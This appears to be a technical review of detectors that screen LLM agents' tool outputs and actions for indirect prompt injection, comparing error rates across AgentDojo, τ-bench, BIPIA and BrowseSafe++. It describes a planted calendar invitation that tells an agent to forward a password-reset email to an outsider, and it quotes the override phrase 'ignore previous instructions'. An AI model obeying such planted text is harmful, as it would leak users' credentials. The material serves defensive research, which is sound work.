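# How well threat detectors protect LLM agents from manipulated tool outputs

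## How a detector screens what an agent's tools return

An LLM agent is a large language model connected to software tools that let it search a mailbox, read a calendar, open a web page or make a payment on a user's behalf. Someone other than the user wrote much of the text these tools return. An attacker can put instructions in that text, and the agent may carry them out. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A common defence is a threat detector (or threat classifier), a separate program that examines what a tool has returned, or what the agent proposes to do next, and decides whether it is a threat. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, calls detectors the easiest defence to adopt because they need no change to the agent or its model.

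### The agent loop

A user might ask an agent to find out when Thursday's meeting with the auditors starts and email the time to a colleague, Priya. The software around the model, called the harness, adds this request to the model's context, the text the model works from. The context already contains the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and its arguments, in this case a calendar search for Thursday. The harness runs the search and appends the result, called the tool output, to the context. The model then processes the whole context again and produces either another tool call, such as one to send the email, or a final answer. Longer tasks repeat this loop many times.

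The calendar tool returns a list of events, each with a title, a start time and a free-text description. Suppose an outsider has sent the user an invitation for Thursday. Its description looks like an ordinary agenda except for the last two lines, where the outsider asks any assistant handling the calendar to find the latest password-reset email and forward it to an outside address.

An ordinary calendar program would only display those lines, but the model receives them as more text in the same context as the user's request, and their position does not mark them as data. Microsoft likewise tells developers that a model cannot distinguish the developer's instructions from instructions inside material it has to summarise. The agent's next tool call may therefore be a search for password resets. Each step after that looks normal because the user did give the agent permission to search the mailbox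 and send messages.

Developers train models to give some sources priority over others, and many injections fail, so "cannot tell" slightly overstates how models behave. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) looked at recorded runs of ten models that faced one standard injection with no detector in place, and the attacker succeeded in 17.6% of the runs. Even at that rate, an attacker can succeed by sending many invitations.

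Greshake, Endres and colleagues named the attack "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023). They showed that a third party could manipulate a model by leaving text where the model would later retrieve it. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the user, trying to get a model to ignore its restrictions. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion engines, and found that text on a web page worked even when visitors could not see it. They compared processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. They also noted that some systems of the time filtered the user's input but not retrieved text, which a detector on tool outputs is meant to screen.

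### What the attacker controls

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. In Liu's threat model, the attacker controls part of what some tool returns, such as an event description, an email body, a review on a booking site or a cell in a table. The attacker cannot change the user's request, the agent or the detector. In the running example, the outsider writes one event's description but does not control the other events on the calendar.

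Screening only tool outputs does not cover some related attacks. One is a direct attack, in which the user types malicious instructions. Microsoft (2026) describes another, in which someone upstream edits the description of a tool that a company has already approved. Agents read tool descriptions as guidance on how to use the tools, so the edit can redirect an agent before any tool has returned output for the detector to examine.

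Liu also classifies attackers' goals, and the differences matter for detection. An action goal is to make the agent do something consequential, such as forward the password email. A task-irrelevant goal is to make it perform an unrelated chore. A task-relevant goal is to change how it answers the user's own question, for instance by having it reply in an encoded form.

Authors also make different assumptions about how much the attacker knows about the detector. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, assumes the attacker has the detector's source code and thresholds. Liu uses static attacks, which are fixed texts written without reference to the defence under test. He says his detection figures would be lower against an adaptive attacker, who revises the text in response to the defence.

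### Before the agent reads, or before it acts

A detector can screen at either of two points. It can check a tool's output before the harness adds it to the context, so that the agent never sees an injection the detector catches. Or it can check the tool call the model proposes before the harness executes it. By then the agent has already read any injection, which may have worked. For example, the detector might examine a request to forward a password-reset email to a stranger, when the user had asked for the time of a meeting.

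Some products scan both the agent's tool calls and what the tools return. Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for building agents, can scan both, along with the user's input and the final output, though the two tool scans are still labeled a preview. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent with one scanner that checks everything tools return and a second classifier that approves or blocks actions before they run. File reads and searches skip the second classifier because they don't change anything.

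The second classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the tool outputs so that planted text cannot reach the classifier, and strips out the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action. The classifier can still flag many harmful actions without this material. If a file tells the agent to post a set of secret keys to a web address, for example, posting them conflicts with what the user asked for, and the classifier does not need to see the file to detect that. However, it cannot trace where the agent got its information. When the agent acts on a job number that the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

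Screening actions can also miss false information. Suppose the lines planted in the calendar say only that the auditors' meeting has moved to four o'clock. The agent emails Priya the wrong time, but no tool call looks out of place because the user asked for the email. However, an action screen can also stop harmful actions that no attacker caused. Anthropic tuned its classifier mostly on overeager behaviour, such as an agent that tries to delete remote code branches after a vague request to clean up. *StepGuard* (2026) also runs its guard model before tools execute.

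### Text classifiers, judges and probes

Most open-source detectors follow one of two designs, according to Munirathinam, who develops a competing tool. The simpler design matches fixed text patterns, such as "ignore previous instructions", and misses paraphrases. The other is a fine-tuned text classifier, a small language model that its developers have trained further on texts labelled harmless or malicious. It takes the tool output's text and returns a score, typically between 0 and 1.

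Such a classifier needs little compute. PromptGuard 2, which Chennabasappa and colleagues released at Meta, comes in versions of 86 million and 22 million parameters. On a data-centre GPU, they take 92.4 and 19.3 milliseconds respectively to score 512 tokens, a few hundred words. Many classifiers can't accept more than 512 tokens at once. For longer inputs, Liu followed each detector's documentation, truncating the text for most of them and, for a few, splitting it into windows and keeping the highest score. Truncation may leave an injection in the last event of a busy week unscored.

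A text classifier usually does not receive the user's request, yet a line such as "forward the minutes to finance" can be harmless or an attack depending on the task. Meta's first PromptGuard was meant to detect any attempt to redirect an agent, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about the user's intent. Version 2 therefore targets only explicit jailbreak techniques, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. A politely worded request in a calendar event may fall outside that scope.

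A judge is a general-purpose language model that a developer prompts for a verdict. The developer chooses its input, which can include the user's request. Liu gave two judges the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. He scored the output by comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" as its first word. Chennabasappa and colleagues give their judge, AlignmentCheck, a longer input. It compares the running record of the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's stated objective.

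Judges take more computing time. Liu's judge ran a model of seven or eight billion parameters on every tool output, and a judge that writes out its reasoning before answering takes longer still. Anthropic limits this time by using two stages. The first returns a single yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second, where the same model reasons at length.

A judge's verdict also depends on how the developer words the question. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) gave one model four differently worded prompts. The share of indirect injections it caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false alarm rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%. Fomin treats each wording as a fixed setting that cannot be adjusted smoothly. Liu's use of the Yes and No probabilities avoids this limitation if the operator can obtain them from the model. A judge that reads tool outputs is also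 a language model exposed to the attacker's text. Anthropic avoided that exposure by withholding the text from its action classifier.

The third design, a probe, works from a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Fomin runs the input through a model, takes the vector of activations **h** at one layer at the last token of the input, and computes

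score = σ(**w** · **h** + b)

where the weights **w** and the offset b come from training on labelled examples and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. This is ordinary logistic regression. If the agent's own model supplies the activations, the extra computation is close to nothing, since the model has to process the text anyway. The activations exist only once the model has taken in the tool output, but the probe can still deliver its score before the model generates its next step.

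A probe's real price is access. Providers that sell a model only through an interface do not normally expose its activations. Fomin suggests running a smaller open model alongside the agent for the purpose, which brings back the cost of a second model. (The word needs some care: Anthropic calls its scanner for tool outputs a "probe" without stating that it reads activations.)

### What happens after a flag

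The bluntest response to a flagged tool output is to drop all of it. In an example from Chennabasappa and colleagues, an LLM travel agent fetches a poisoned blog page and the system removes the page from the context. In the calendar example, dropping the whole output would remove the auditors' meeting along with the fake invitation, so the agent could not answer the user.

Removing only the suspect passage would keep the start times, but it requires a detector that can locate that passage. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) is one attempt at this. Microsoft objects that sanitising loses information and needs retuning as attackers adapt. Anthropic's scanner leaves the suspect output intact at this stage and attaches a warning telling the agent to distrust the content and keep to what the user asked.

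A system can also halt the agent, which AlignmentCheck does as soon as it detects that the agent's goal has shifted. Anthropic's action classifier is more lenient. It refuses only the single action, gives the agent the reason and lets it look for a safer way. After three refusals in a row or twenty in total, it hands the matter to a person. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) recommends asking a person to confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that users may click through without looking. Anthropic's finding that its users accepted 93% of permission prompts supports this concern.

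The mildest response is to log the verdict and let the agent continue. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a detector for planted instructions in documents and emails, returns two values, "detected" and "filtered", so an operator can record an attack without blocking it. Logging alone helps operators learn how often a detector raises false alarms, but it doesn't stop attacks. Microsoft's table of supported actions in Foundry lists this option for models but not for agents.

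### Counting errors

Detectors that return a score need a threshold, the value above which the system treats an input as a threat. Raising the threshold flags fewer harmless inputs but misses more threats. The invented counts below describe a detector that screens 1,000 harmless tool outputs from 200 harmless tasks and 100 outputs that each contain an injection, one per attacked run. The system drops whatever the detector flags.

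| | No detector | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless outputs flagged, of 1,000 | – | 50 | 10 |
| Injected outputs flagged, of 100 | – | 90 | 60 |
| Harmless tasks with at least one flag, of 200 | – | 40 | 10 |
| Harmless tasks completed, of 200 | 160 | 128 | 152 |
| Attacked runs where the attacker succeeds, of 100 | 30 | 3 | 12 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless tool outputs that the detector flags. Here it is 5% (50 out of 1,000) at the lower threshold and 1% at the higher. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of injected tool outputs that it flags, which is 90% at the lower threshold and 60% at the higher. The remaining injections are false negatives, or misses. This detector's TPR at 1% FPR is therefore 60%. Liu prefers that figure because a working agent receives far more harmless outputs than injected ones. He concedes that he set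 each threshold on the same harmless outputs he then tested on, which makes the detectors look better than they would in practice, where an operator has to choose a threshold in advance.

The lower rows are calculated over tasks and runs. The blocked-task rate is the share of harmless tasks with at least one flagged output. At the lower threshold it is 20%, although the FPR is only 5%, because a task usually involves several tool outputs and one false alarm can be enough to disrupt it. Task success is the share of tasks that the agent completes. The first column provides a baseline for it, since agents fail at many tasks even without a detector.

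The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is met. It depends on the agent as much as on the detector. The invented agent follows three in ten of the injections that reach it, so the 40 that get past the higher threshold produce only 12 successful attacks. If the agent followed more injections, the same detector would have a higher ASR but the same TPR. A low ASR alone is therefore weak evidence that a detector works well.

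Most of the test material in Liu's study comes from three public benchmarks. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes 97 tasks and 629 security test cases in simulated office, banking, travel and team-chat environments, with places for injections inside the data. *τ-bench* (2024) simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. It contains no attacks, so Liu added them to product names, which a seller would write on a real marketplace. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) introduced BIPIA, which plants instructions in emails, tables, code and other content and tests how a model responds.

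An attack success rate (ASR) from one benchmark can't be applied to another, partly because testers define success differently. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo uses fixed checks on the state of the simulated environment after the run, such as whether an email was sent. For BIPIA, *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* uses a language model to read the response and count any influence from the planted text as a success. The model is instructed to lean towards "true" when unsure. If an agent mentions the odd request in the calendar event and then declines it, the attack would count as a failure in AgentDojo but could well count as a success in this BIPIA evaluation.

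## False positives: harmless tool outputs that are flagged

False positives hurt users even when nobody is attacking. If the system drops every output the detector flags, the agent loses a calendar listing or payment confirmation that it needed. Measuring how often this happens requires tool outputs that are known to be harmless. Outputs recorded from a live agent are poorly suited to this, because they depend on what the model happened to do and somebody has to read and label each one.

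### Replaying the correct tool calls

Liu avoided both problems by collecting tool outputs without running a model. AgentDojo includes the tool calls that solve each of its tasks. He ran those calls in the simulated environment with no attack planted and saved each output exactly as AgentDojo formats it for an agent. Every flag on these outputs is therefore an error. This gave him 339 outputs from 97 tasks, and the same procedure gave him 1,533 more from 675 τ-bench tasks. AgentDojo writes its records in YAML, a format of indented field names and values, while τ-bench uses JSON, which puts similar content in braces and quotation marks.

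He then ran fifteen detectors on these outputs at their default threshold of 0.5. He had already dropped two others that flagged every passage of software documentation he gave them. One of those also flagged plain sentences such as "The weather is nice today." For comparison, he scored 7,504 passages of ordinary text from business emails, educational web pages and README files from software projects. The table shows eight of the fifteen detectors.

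| Detector | Ordinary text flagged | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| PromptGuard 1 | 5.8% | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.3% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
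| PromptGuard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 (22M) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

With no attacker present, ProtectAI v2 would stop more than two thirds of AgentDojo's tasks, while Horizon-Labs, a 2026 detector trained on tool responses and documents, would stop none. On τ-bench, the two judges that Liu tested flag 4.4% and 5.4% of outputs and block 9.0% and 9.6% of tasks.

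The errors are often hard to explain. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a single line confirming the update, and PIGuard gives that line the highest possible score, 1.00, so raising the threshold would not prevent the false positive.

Labelling errors can also inflate a false-positive rate. When Liu first added attacks to the AgentDojo environment, he labelled an output harmless if a search for the attacker's text found nothing. YAML breaks long text across lines, so the search failed on every output that carried one of the attacks, and correct detections of those attacks counted as false positives. He now replays each call with and without the attack and labels the output injected if the two versions differ.

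### Why tests on ordinary text mislead

The AgentDojo and τ-bench columns rank the detectors similarly by how often they flag harmless tool outputs. Liu measured a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.67 between the two rankings, where 1 means they are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. False positive rates on ordinary text are much worse at predicting those on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 over-flags tool outputs but flags only 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, so a team that tested it on its own correspondence would expect few false positives. Qualifire Sentinel flags 18.2% of ordinary text but almost no tool outputs, and the same team would probably have rejected it.

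Tool outputs contain field names, brackets, identifiers and very short confirmations, which are rare in prose. Liu tested whether this form affects false positives by changing it and leaving the content alone. Stripping the markup from READMEs cut PIGuard's false-positive rate on them from 24.6% to 5.6%, and ProtectAI v2's from 9.8% to 4.2%. Removing the YAML field names from AgentDojo outputs, leaving only the values, cut PIGuard's rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still caught about the same share of injections.

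That starting figure of 20.0% is lower than the 29.5% in the table because it covers only the outputs that AgentDojo's attacks leave unchanged. The attacks alter 144 of the 339 outputs and leave 195 alone. When all 339 are clean, PIGuard flags 100 of them, including 39 of the 195. The other 61 flags fall on the 144 outputs that an attacker could have altered, a rate of about 42%. The same calculation for ProtectAI v2 gives 44%. False alarms are about twice as common on emails, event descriptions and similar material written by outsiders, which an operator can't simply exempt from screening.

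Declaring the input type had a larger effect. Sheltron, a small detector from 2026, accepts a label stating where a text came from. Changing the label from "other" to "tool_result" cut its false-positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. On AgentDojo, the rate fell by almost two thirds, to 10.6%. But when Liu gave Sheltron the user's request through an input field meant for trusted text, a use Sheltron's developers do not document, the τ-bench rate rose back to 69.7%.

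These changes require almost nothing from an operator, but they do not make a poor detector good. PIGuard and ProtectAI v2 still miss most AgentDojo injections when the threshold limits false alarms to 1%.

### From flagged outputs to blocked tasks

How far the blocked-task rate exceeds the false-positive rate depends on the number of outputs in a task. Suppose a detector flags each harmless output with probability f, independently of the others, and a task involves n outputs. A single output passes with probability 1 − f, and all n pass with probability (1 − f)^n. The task is blocked in every other case, so

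blocked-task rate = 1 − (1 − f)^n

AgentDojo has 339 outputs over 97 tasks, so n averages about 3.5. The table compares the formula's prediction with Liu's measurements. The last column shows the number of flags per blocked task.

| Detector | Outputs flagged, of 339 | Predicted tasks blocked | Measured tasks blocked | Flags per blocked task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 102 | 71% | 69.1% | 1.5 |
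| PIGuard | 100 | 71% | 59.8% | 1.7 |
| PromptGuard 1 | 108 | 74% | 53.6% | 2.1 |

The prediction is close for ProtectAI v2 and too high for the other two. One reason it can be too high is that tasks differ in length. If f were 30% and every task had 3.5 outputs, the formula would predict that the detector blocks 71% of tasks. If half the tasks had one output and half had six, the average would still be 3.5, but the detector would block 30% of the short tasks and 88% of the long ones, or 59% overall. Later outputs in a long task add little to this rate because the detector has probably already blocked the task.

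Unequal lengths can't explain the difference between detectors, though, because all of them screened the same 97 tasks. PIGuard raised two fewer flags than ProtectAI v2 but blocked nine fewer tasks. PromptGuard 1 raised the most flags of the three and blocked the fewest tasks. PIGuard and PromptGuard 1 must therefore have often flagged the same task several times. This is plausible when a task calls one tool repeatedly and the detector reacts to that tool's format. Some of the gap may also be chance, since 97 tasks is a small sample. Liu's 95% intervals are 60–78% for ProtectAI v2 and 51–70% for PIGuard, so the predicted 71% is inside the first and just above the second.

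The formula is still useful as a rough, usually pessimistic estimate for planning. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it predicts that a detector blocks 3.5% of tasks of AgentDojo's average length, 18% of tasks with 20 outputs and about 40% of tasks with 50. To keep the rate for 50-output tasks under 5%, an operator would need a detector that flags only about one harmless output in a thousand.

### How many flags are correct

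Someone who has to review the alerts needs to know the share of flags that point to a real injection, which is called precision. It depends on the two error rates and also on how common injections are. If a share π of all outputs contain one, then

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Horizon-Labs, the best-performing detector on AgentDojo, catches 82% of injections there at a 1% false-positive rate. If one output in 1,000 is injected, a detector with these rates would flag 82 of the 100 injected outputs in a set of 100,000. It would also flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 82 of the 1,081 flags, or about 8%, would be correct.

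For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%. Current tests are too small to show that a detector meets this target. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs at its default threshold, but a detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.9% would also have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none. Ruling out rates above 0.08% with 95% confidence would take around 3,700 harmless outputs with no flags.

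*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines the same problem for detectors that check the record of a finished session for signs that an attacker took over the agent. In the published evaluations it audits, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of the paper's own detectors has an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it scores a random attacked session above a random harmless one 87.9% of the time. The AUROC does not depend on how common attacks are, but precision does. At an assumed attack rate of 2%, the detector's precision is 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.

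They also found that the choice of harmless examples matters as much as the attack rate. At a 2% attack rate, the same detector's precision is 0.117 when the harmless sessions are ordinary and 0.039 when they are "hard negatives", harmless sessions that resemble attacks. Using a better model can help considerably. Abbasi and colleagues ran Meta's AlignmentCheck prompt on AgentDojo sessions with two models. With a compressed Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions, for a precision of 0.096 at the 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8%, for a precision of 0.320, so about two in three alerts would still be false.

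Low precision does the most harm when a person has to act on each flag. A reviewer who sees a dozen false alerts for each real one may start approving flagged outputs without reading them. The Frontier Model Forum warns of the same problem with confirmation prompts. If the system drops flagged outputs automatically, the blocked-task rate is a better measure of the harm than precision.

Data from a browser agent in real use provide a rough check on this arithmetic. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from about 603,000 web pages that the agent's own classifier had flagged over roughly a year. They added pages that matched suspicious text patterns, removed duplicates and had three language models cast a total of six votes on each of the remaining 1.09 million pages. Only 58,036 pages got the four votes needed to count as containing a working injection. Even if the classifier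 had flagged all of those pages, at most about one flag in ten was correct by this count. The true share could be somewhat higher if the vote rejected real injections.

### Attacked pages and their clean copies

Unlike the replay, BrowseSafe++, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built from those pages, pairs every attacked page with a clean copy that differs only in lacking the injection. In most detection tests, the harmless and attacked examples come from different places, so a detector can score well by recognising the topic or layout of the attacked pages without recognising the injections.

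A language model rewrites each page that survived the vote, replacing real names, brands and prose with invented ones, but the injection's wording stays the same. The researchers insert the injection into the rewritten page to make the attacked version and use the page without it as the clean copy. They convert both into several formats, including HTML, Markdown (a plainer text format) and the accessibility tree, a structured outline that browsers supply to screen readers. Another model checks that the injection survives each conversion and that the clean copy looks harmless in every format. If a pair fails, the researchers move the injection and try again, and they discard the pair after three failures. Of the resulting 38,675 pairs, 32,187 contain injections found on live websites and the rest come from an earlier benchmark. The researchers kept 9,175 pairs for testing.

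These clean copies come from pages where somebody had planted an injection, so they are not a sample of the ordinary web and may be harder than average to classify. However, the check discards clean copies that a model flags as suspicious, and those are likely to be the pages that would cause the most false alarms.

Sixteen models acted as judges. Each received one page and a detection prompt, which included an instruction to prefer the "safe" verdict unless malicious intent was clear. They did not see the user's task. The table gives results for the HTML format. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of injections caught, on a scale of 0 to 100.

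| Detector | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard (trained, 0.8B parameters) | 98.29 | 1.35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 | 14.32% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, answered pages only | 90.44 | 6.53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32 | 20.99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.85 | 22.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.22 | 25.32% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, refusals counted as flags | 86.56 | 23.57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 | 4.03% |
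| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.90 | 66.92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.76 | 1.41% |

GPT-6 Astra has the highest F1 of the general-purpose models but flags one in seven clean pages. These false positives barely lower its F1 because half the test pages contain attacks, although an agent that mostly reads clean pages would encounter them often. Llama 3.1 8B has a low false-positive rate because it flags very little.

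Claude Fable 5.1 appears twice because it often declined to give a verdict. On HTML, it refused 18.23% of the clean pages and 41.99% of the attacked ones. Its false-positive rate is 6.53% on the clean pages it answered, but 23.57% on all clean pages if each refusal counts as a flag (18.23% plus 6.53% of the remaining 81.77%). The higher rate applies to a system that blocks every page without a verdict. A system that lets those pages through would have a lower false-positive rate, but it would also admit every attacked page that the model refused. The results for Claude Opus 5.5 leave out the 4–5% of pages for which it gave no valid answer, mostly because of refusals, so its low false-positive rate is also slightly understated.

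BrowseSafe-Guard is the researchers' own detector, and the clean copies are central to its training. For an attacked page x⁺ and its clean copy x⁻, with scores f(x⁺) and f(x⁻), the training adds this penalty to the usual one for wrong answers:

λ · log(1 + exp(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻)))

The penalty, weighted by λ, is large when the attacked page's score does not exceed its clean copy's score by about m. Text that appears in both versions, such as a button label or a cookie notice, can't help the detector tell them apart, so the detector has to learn from the injection.

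The detector's false-positive rate is higher in the other two text formats, at 7.40% in Markdown and 5.77% in the accessibility tree. With a stricter threshold, chosen on separate pages before testing, the rates in all three formats are between 0.83% and 1.24%, but F1 falls to about 90 in Markdown and the accessibility tree. The detector costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, against at least $18.95 for the frontier models. The comparison favours the detector because its training pages came from the same process as the test pages, while the judges had only a prompt. Fomin's experiments showed how much a judge's false alarms depend on the prompt. We don't yet know how well the detector would work on another company's tool outputs.

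Chen and colleagues also measured how false alarms affect an agent's performance. They placed BrowseSafe-Guard in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and replaced each flagged page with a notice. The detector flagged 6.93% of clean pages, and the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 97.85% to 91.21%. Nearly every false flag seems to have made the agent fail a task, which supports Liu's decision to count a task as blocked after a single flag. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Armor*, likewise report that trained classifiers, including PIGuard, substantially reduce how many harmless AgentDojo tasks an agent completes, although they are presenting a competing defence.

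### Over-defence and attempts to train it away

Detectors also flag harmless sentences because they contain words common in attacks, a more familiar cause of false positives than formatting. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024; a different Liu from the author of the replay study) calls this tendency over-defence. ProtectAI v2, for example, flags a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning, and most of its attention weight falls on the word "ignore".

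The NotInject dataset measures this problem with harmless sentences that contain trigger words, which are words much more common in attacks than in harmless prompts. Comparing word frequencies in collections of both produced a list of candidates, and a language model and three human reviewers removed the irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three, which were checked by hand. Every open-source detector tested flagged more than 40% of these harmless sentences.

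One remedy starts with a detector trained normally. The researchers feed it each entry in its vocabulary separately. A single word can't be an attack, so any entry the detector flags reveals a bias. GPT-4o-mini then writes 1,000 harmless texts around the flagged entries, and the researchers add these to the training data. The resulting detector averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary harmless text and NotInject, well ahead of the other open models.

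Some newer guard models produce few false positives on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports none for its own model. Among the models whose results it breaks down by number of trigger words, Granite performs worst, flagging 1.77% of sentences with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three.

Li and Liu's detector, later renamed PIGuard, flags 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, including the password confirmation. Training removed much of its bias against particular words, but it still raises false alarms on structured records, which NotInject does not test.

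*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found a similar limit using only ordinary prompts. The researchers trained detectors that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1 in the usual kind of test, then tried them on harmless prompts about security and prompt design. The best detector flagged 31% of the prompts taken from public chat and instruction collections and 48% of those the researchers had written. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data nearly eliminated the errors on the written prompts, but most of the errors on the public ones remained, however many the researchers added. The look-alikes resembled the written prompts, so the detectors may have learned the style of the examples more than the difference between discussing an attack and making one.

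Changing the threshold did not solve the false-positive problem either. In one training run of Shire and Kim's best detector, 62.8% of the harmless prompts scored below 0.1 and 32.1% scored above 0.9, so most false positives had high scores. None of the detectors they trained, at any threshold or in any training run, kept F1 above 0.95 while flagging fewer than 10% of the public prompts. These prompts are deliberately difficult, and Shire and Kim caution that the rates don't predict how often the detectors would flag harmless inputs in ordinary traffic.

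One of their tests connects the two causes. It changed only the presentation of harmless prompts from the same set, by wrapping them in JSON to imitate a tool output, surrounding them with filler text or adding an official-looking prefix. The best detector flagged 81% of the altered prompts and 38% of the unaltered set.

Training an agent's own model to resist injections can produce the same bias. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested two such methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on 61 harmless samples. The model trained with StruQ refused about 70% of texts containing trigger words, including a note on how to ignore whitespace when comparing files. SecAlign's training data included harmless security documentation to prevent this. The model trained with it refused at most 6.7% of general texts with trigger words, but 45–65% of those that also used security vocabulary.

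Taking the harmless examples from the setting where the detector will be used may be more promising. *CAPTURE* (2025) does this by generating harmless trigger-word texts for particular domains, such as Python programming and stocks, and training a separate detector for each. BrowseSafe-Guard does something similar for web pages with its clean copies. Shire and Kim did not test whether matched examples would have fixed their detectors' errors on the public prompts.

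## False negatives: injections that pass

Released detectors miss many of the static attacks in public benchmarks, even though those attacks were not designed to evade detection. A detector that catches nearly all the attacks in one benchmark may catch almost none in another.

### Detection when false alarms are rare

Liu planted known attacks in three benchmarks. In AgentDojo, he put three of the benchmark's own attack templates everywhere an outsider can write, then replayed the correct tool calls as he had for the harmless outputs. In τ-bench, he added attacks from InjecAgent, a 2024 collection of injections aimed at tool-using agents, to product names. For BIPIA, he inserted the benchmark's attack strings into emails, tables and programming answers. On each benchmark, he set every detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless inputs. The table shows the share of injections caught by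 eight of the fifteen detectors and by the two judges.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PromptGuard 2 (22M) | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
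| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard is the best detector on BIPIA but misses 98% of injections on AgentDojo. Prismor does well on AgentDojo and badly on τ-bench, and Sheltron does the reverse. Horizon-Labs leads on both agent benchmarks but misses most of the injections on BIPIA.

At its default threshold, PIGuard catches 73.1% of AgentDojo's injections but also flags 20.0% of the harmless outputs. Some of those harmless outputs score at the top of the scale, like the password confirmation at 1.00. A threshold high enough to let nearly all harmless outputs through also lets nearly all the injections through.

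A widely used summary figure hides this problem. Suppose a tester lowers the threshold step by step and plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at each step. The result is called the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUC, the same measure as the AUROC that Abbasi and colleagues reported. If s⁺ is the score of a random injected input and s⁻ that of a random harmless one, then

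AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ · P(s⁺ = s⁻)

PIGuard's AUC on AgentDojo is 0.83, on a scale where random scores give 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Performance at false-positive rates below 1% can change the AUC by at most 0.01, because those rates take up only a hundredth of the curve's width. A detector with a higher AUC can therefore catch fewer injections when false alarms have to be rare. Among the earlier detectors that *PromptShield* (2025) compares, PromptGuard has the highest AUC, at 0.874, but InjecGuard (later renamed PIGuard) catches more injections at low false-positive rates.

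### Choosing a detector by its benchmark rank

By Liu's figures, 15 detectors form 105 pairs, of which 53 are in the same order on BIPIA and AgentDojo and 52 are in opposite orders, a Kendall rank correlation of 0.01. Choosing between two detectors by their BIPIA scores would have worked about as well on AgentDojo as tossing a coin. The correlation is 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, the two agent benchmarks, and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, so about two pairs in three are in the same order in each case.

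None of the three correlations is statistically significant, but a moderate relationship could still exist, because with only fifteen detectors a correlation would have to reach roughly 0.38 to be significant. The results do show that a single benchmark can be badly misleading. In a 2025 comparison of nine open guardrails, cited by Liu, researchers concluded from BIPIA's emails and tables that PIGuard detects indirect injections effectively.

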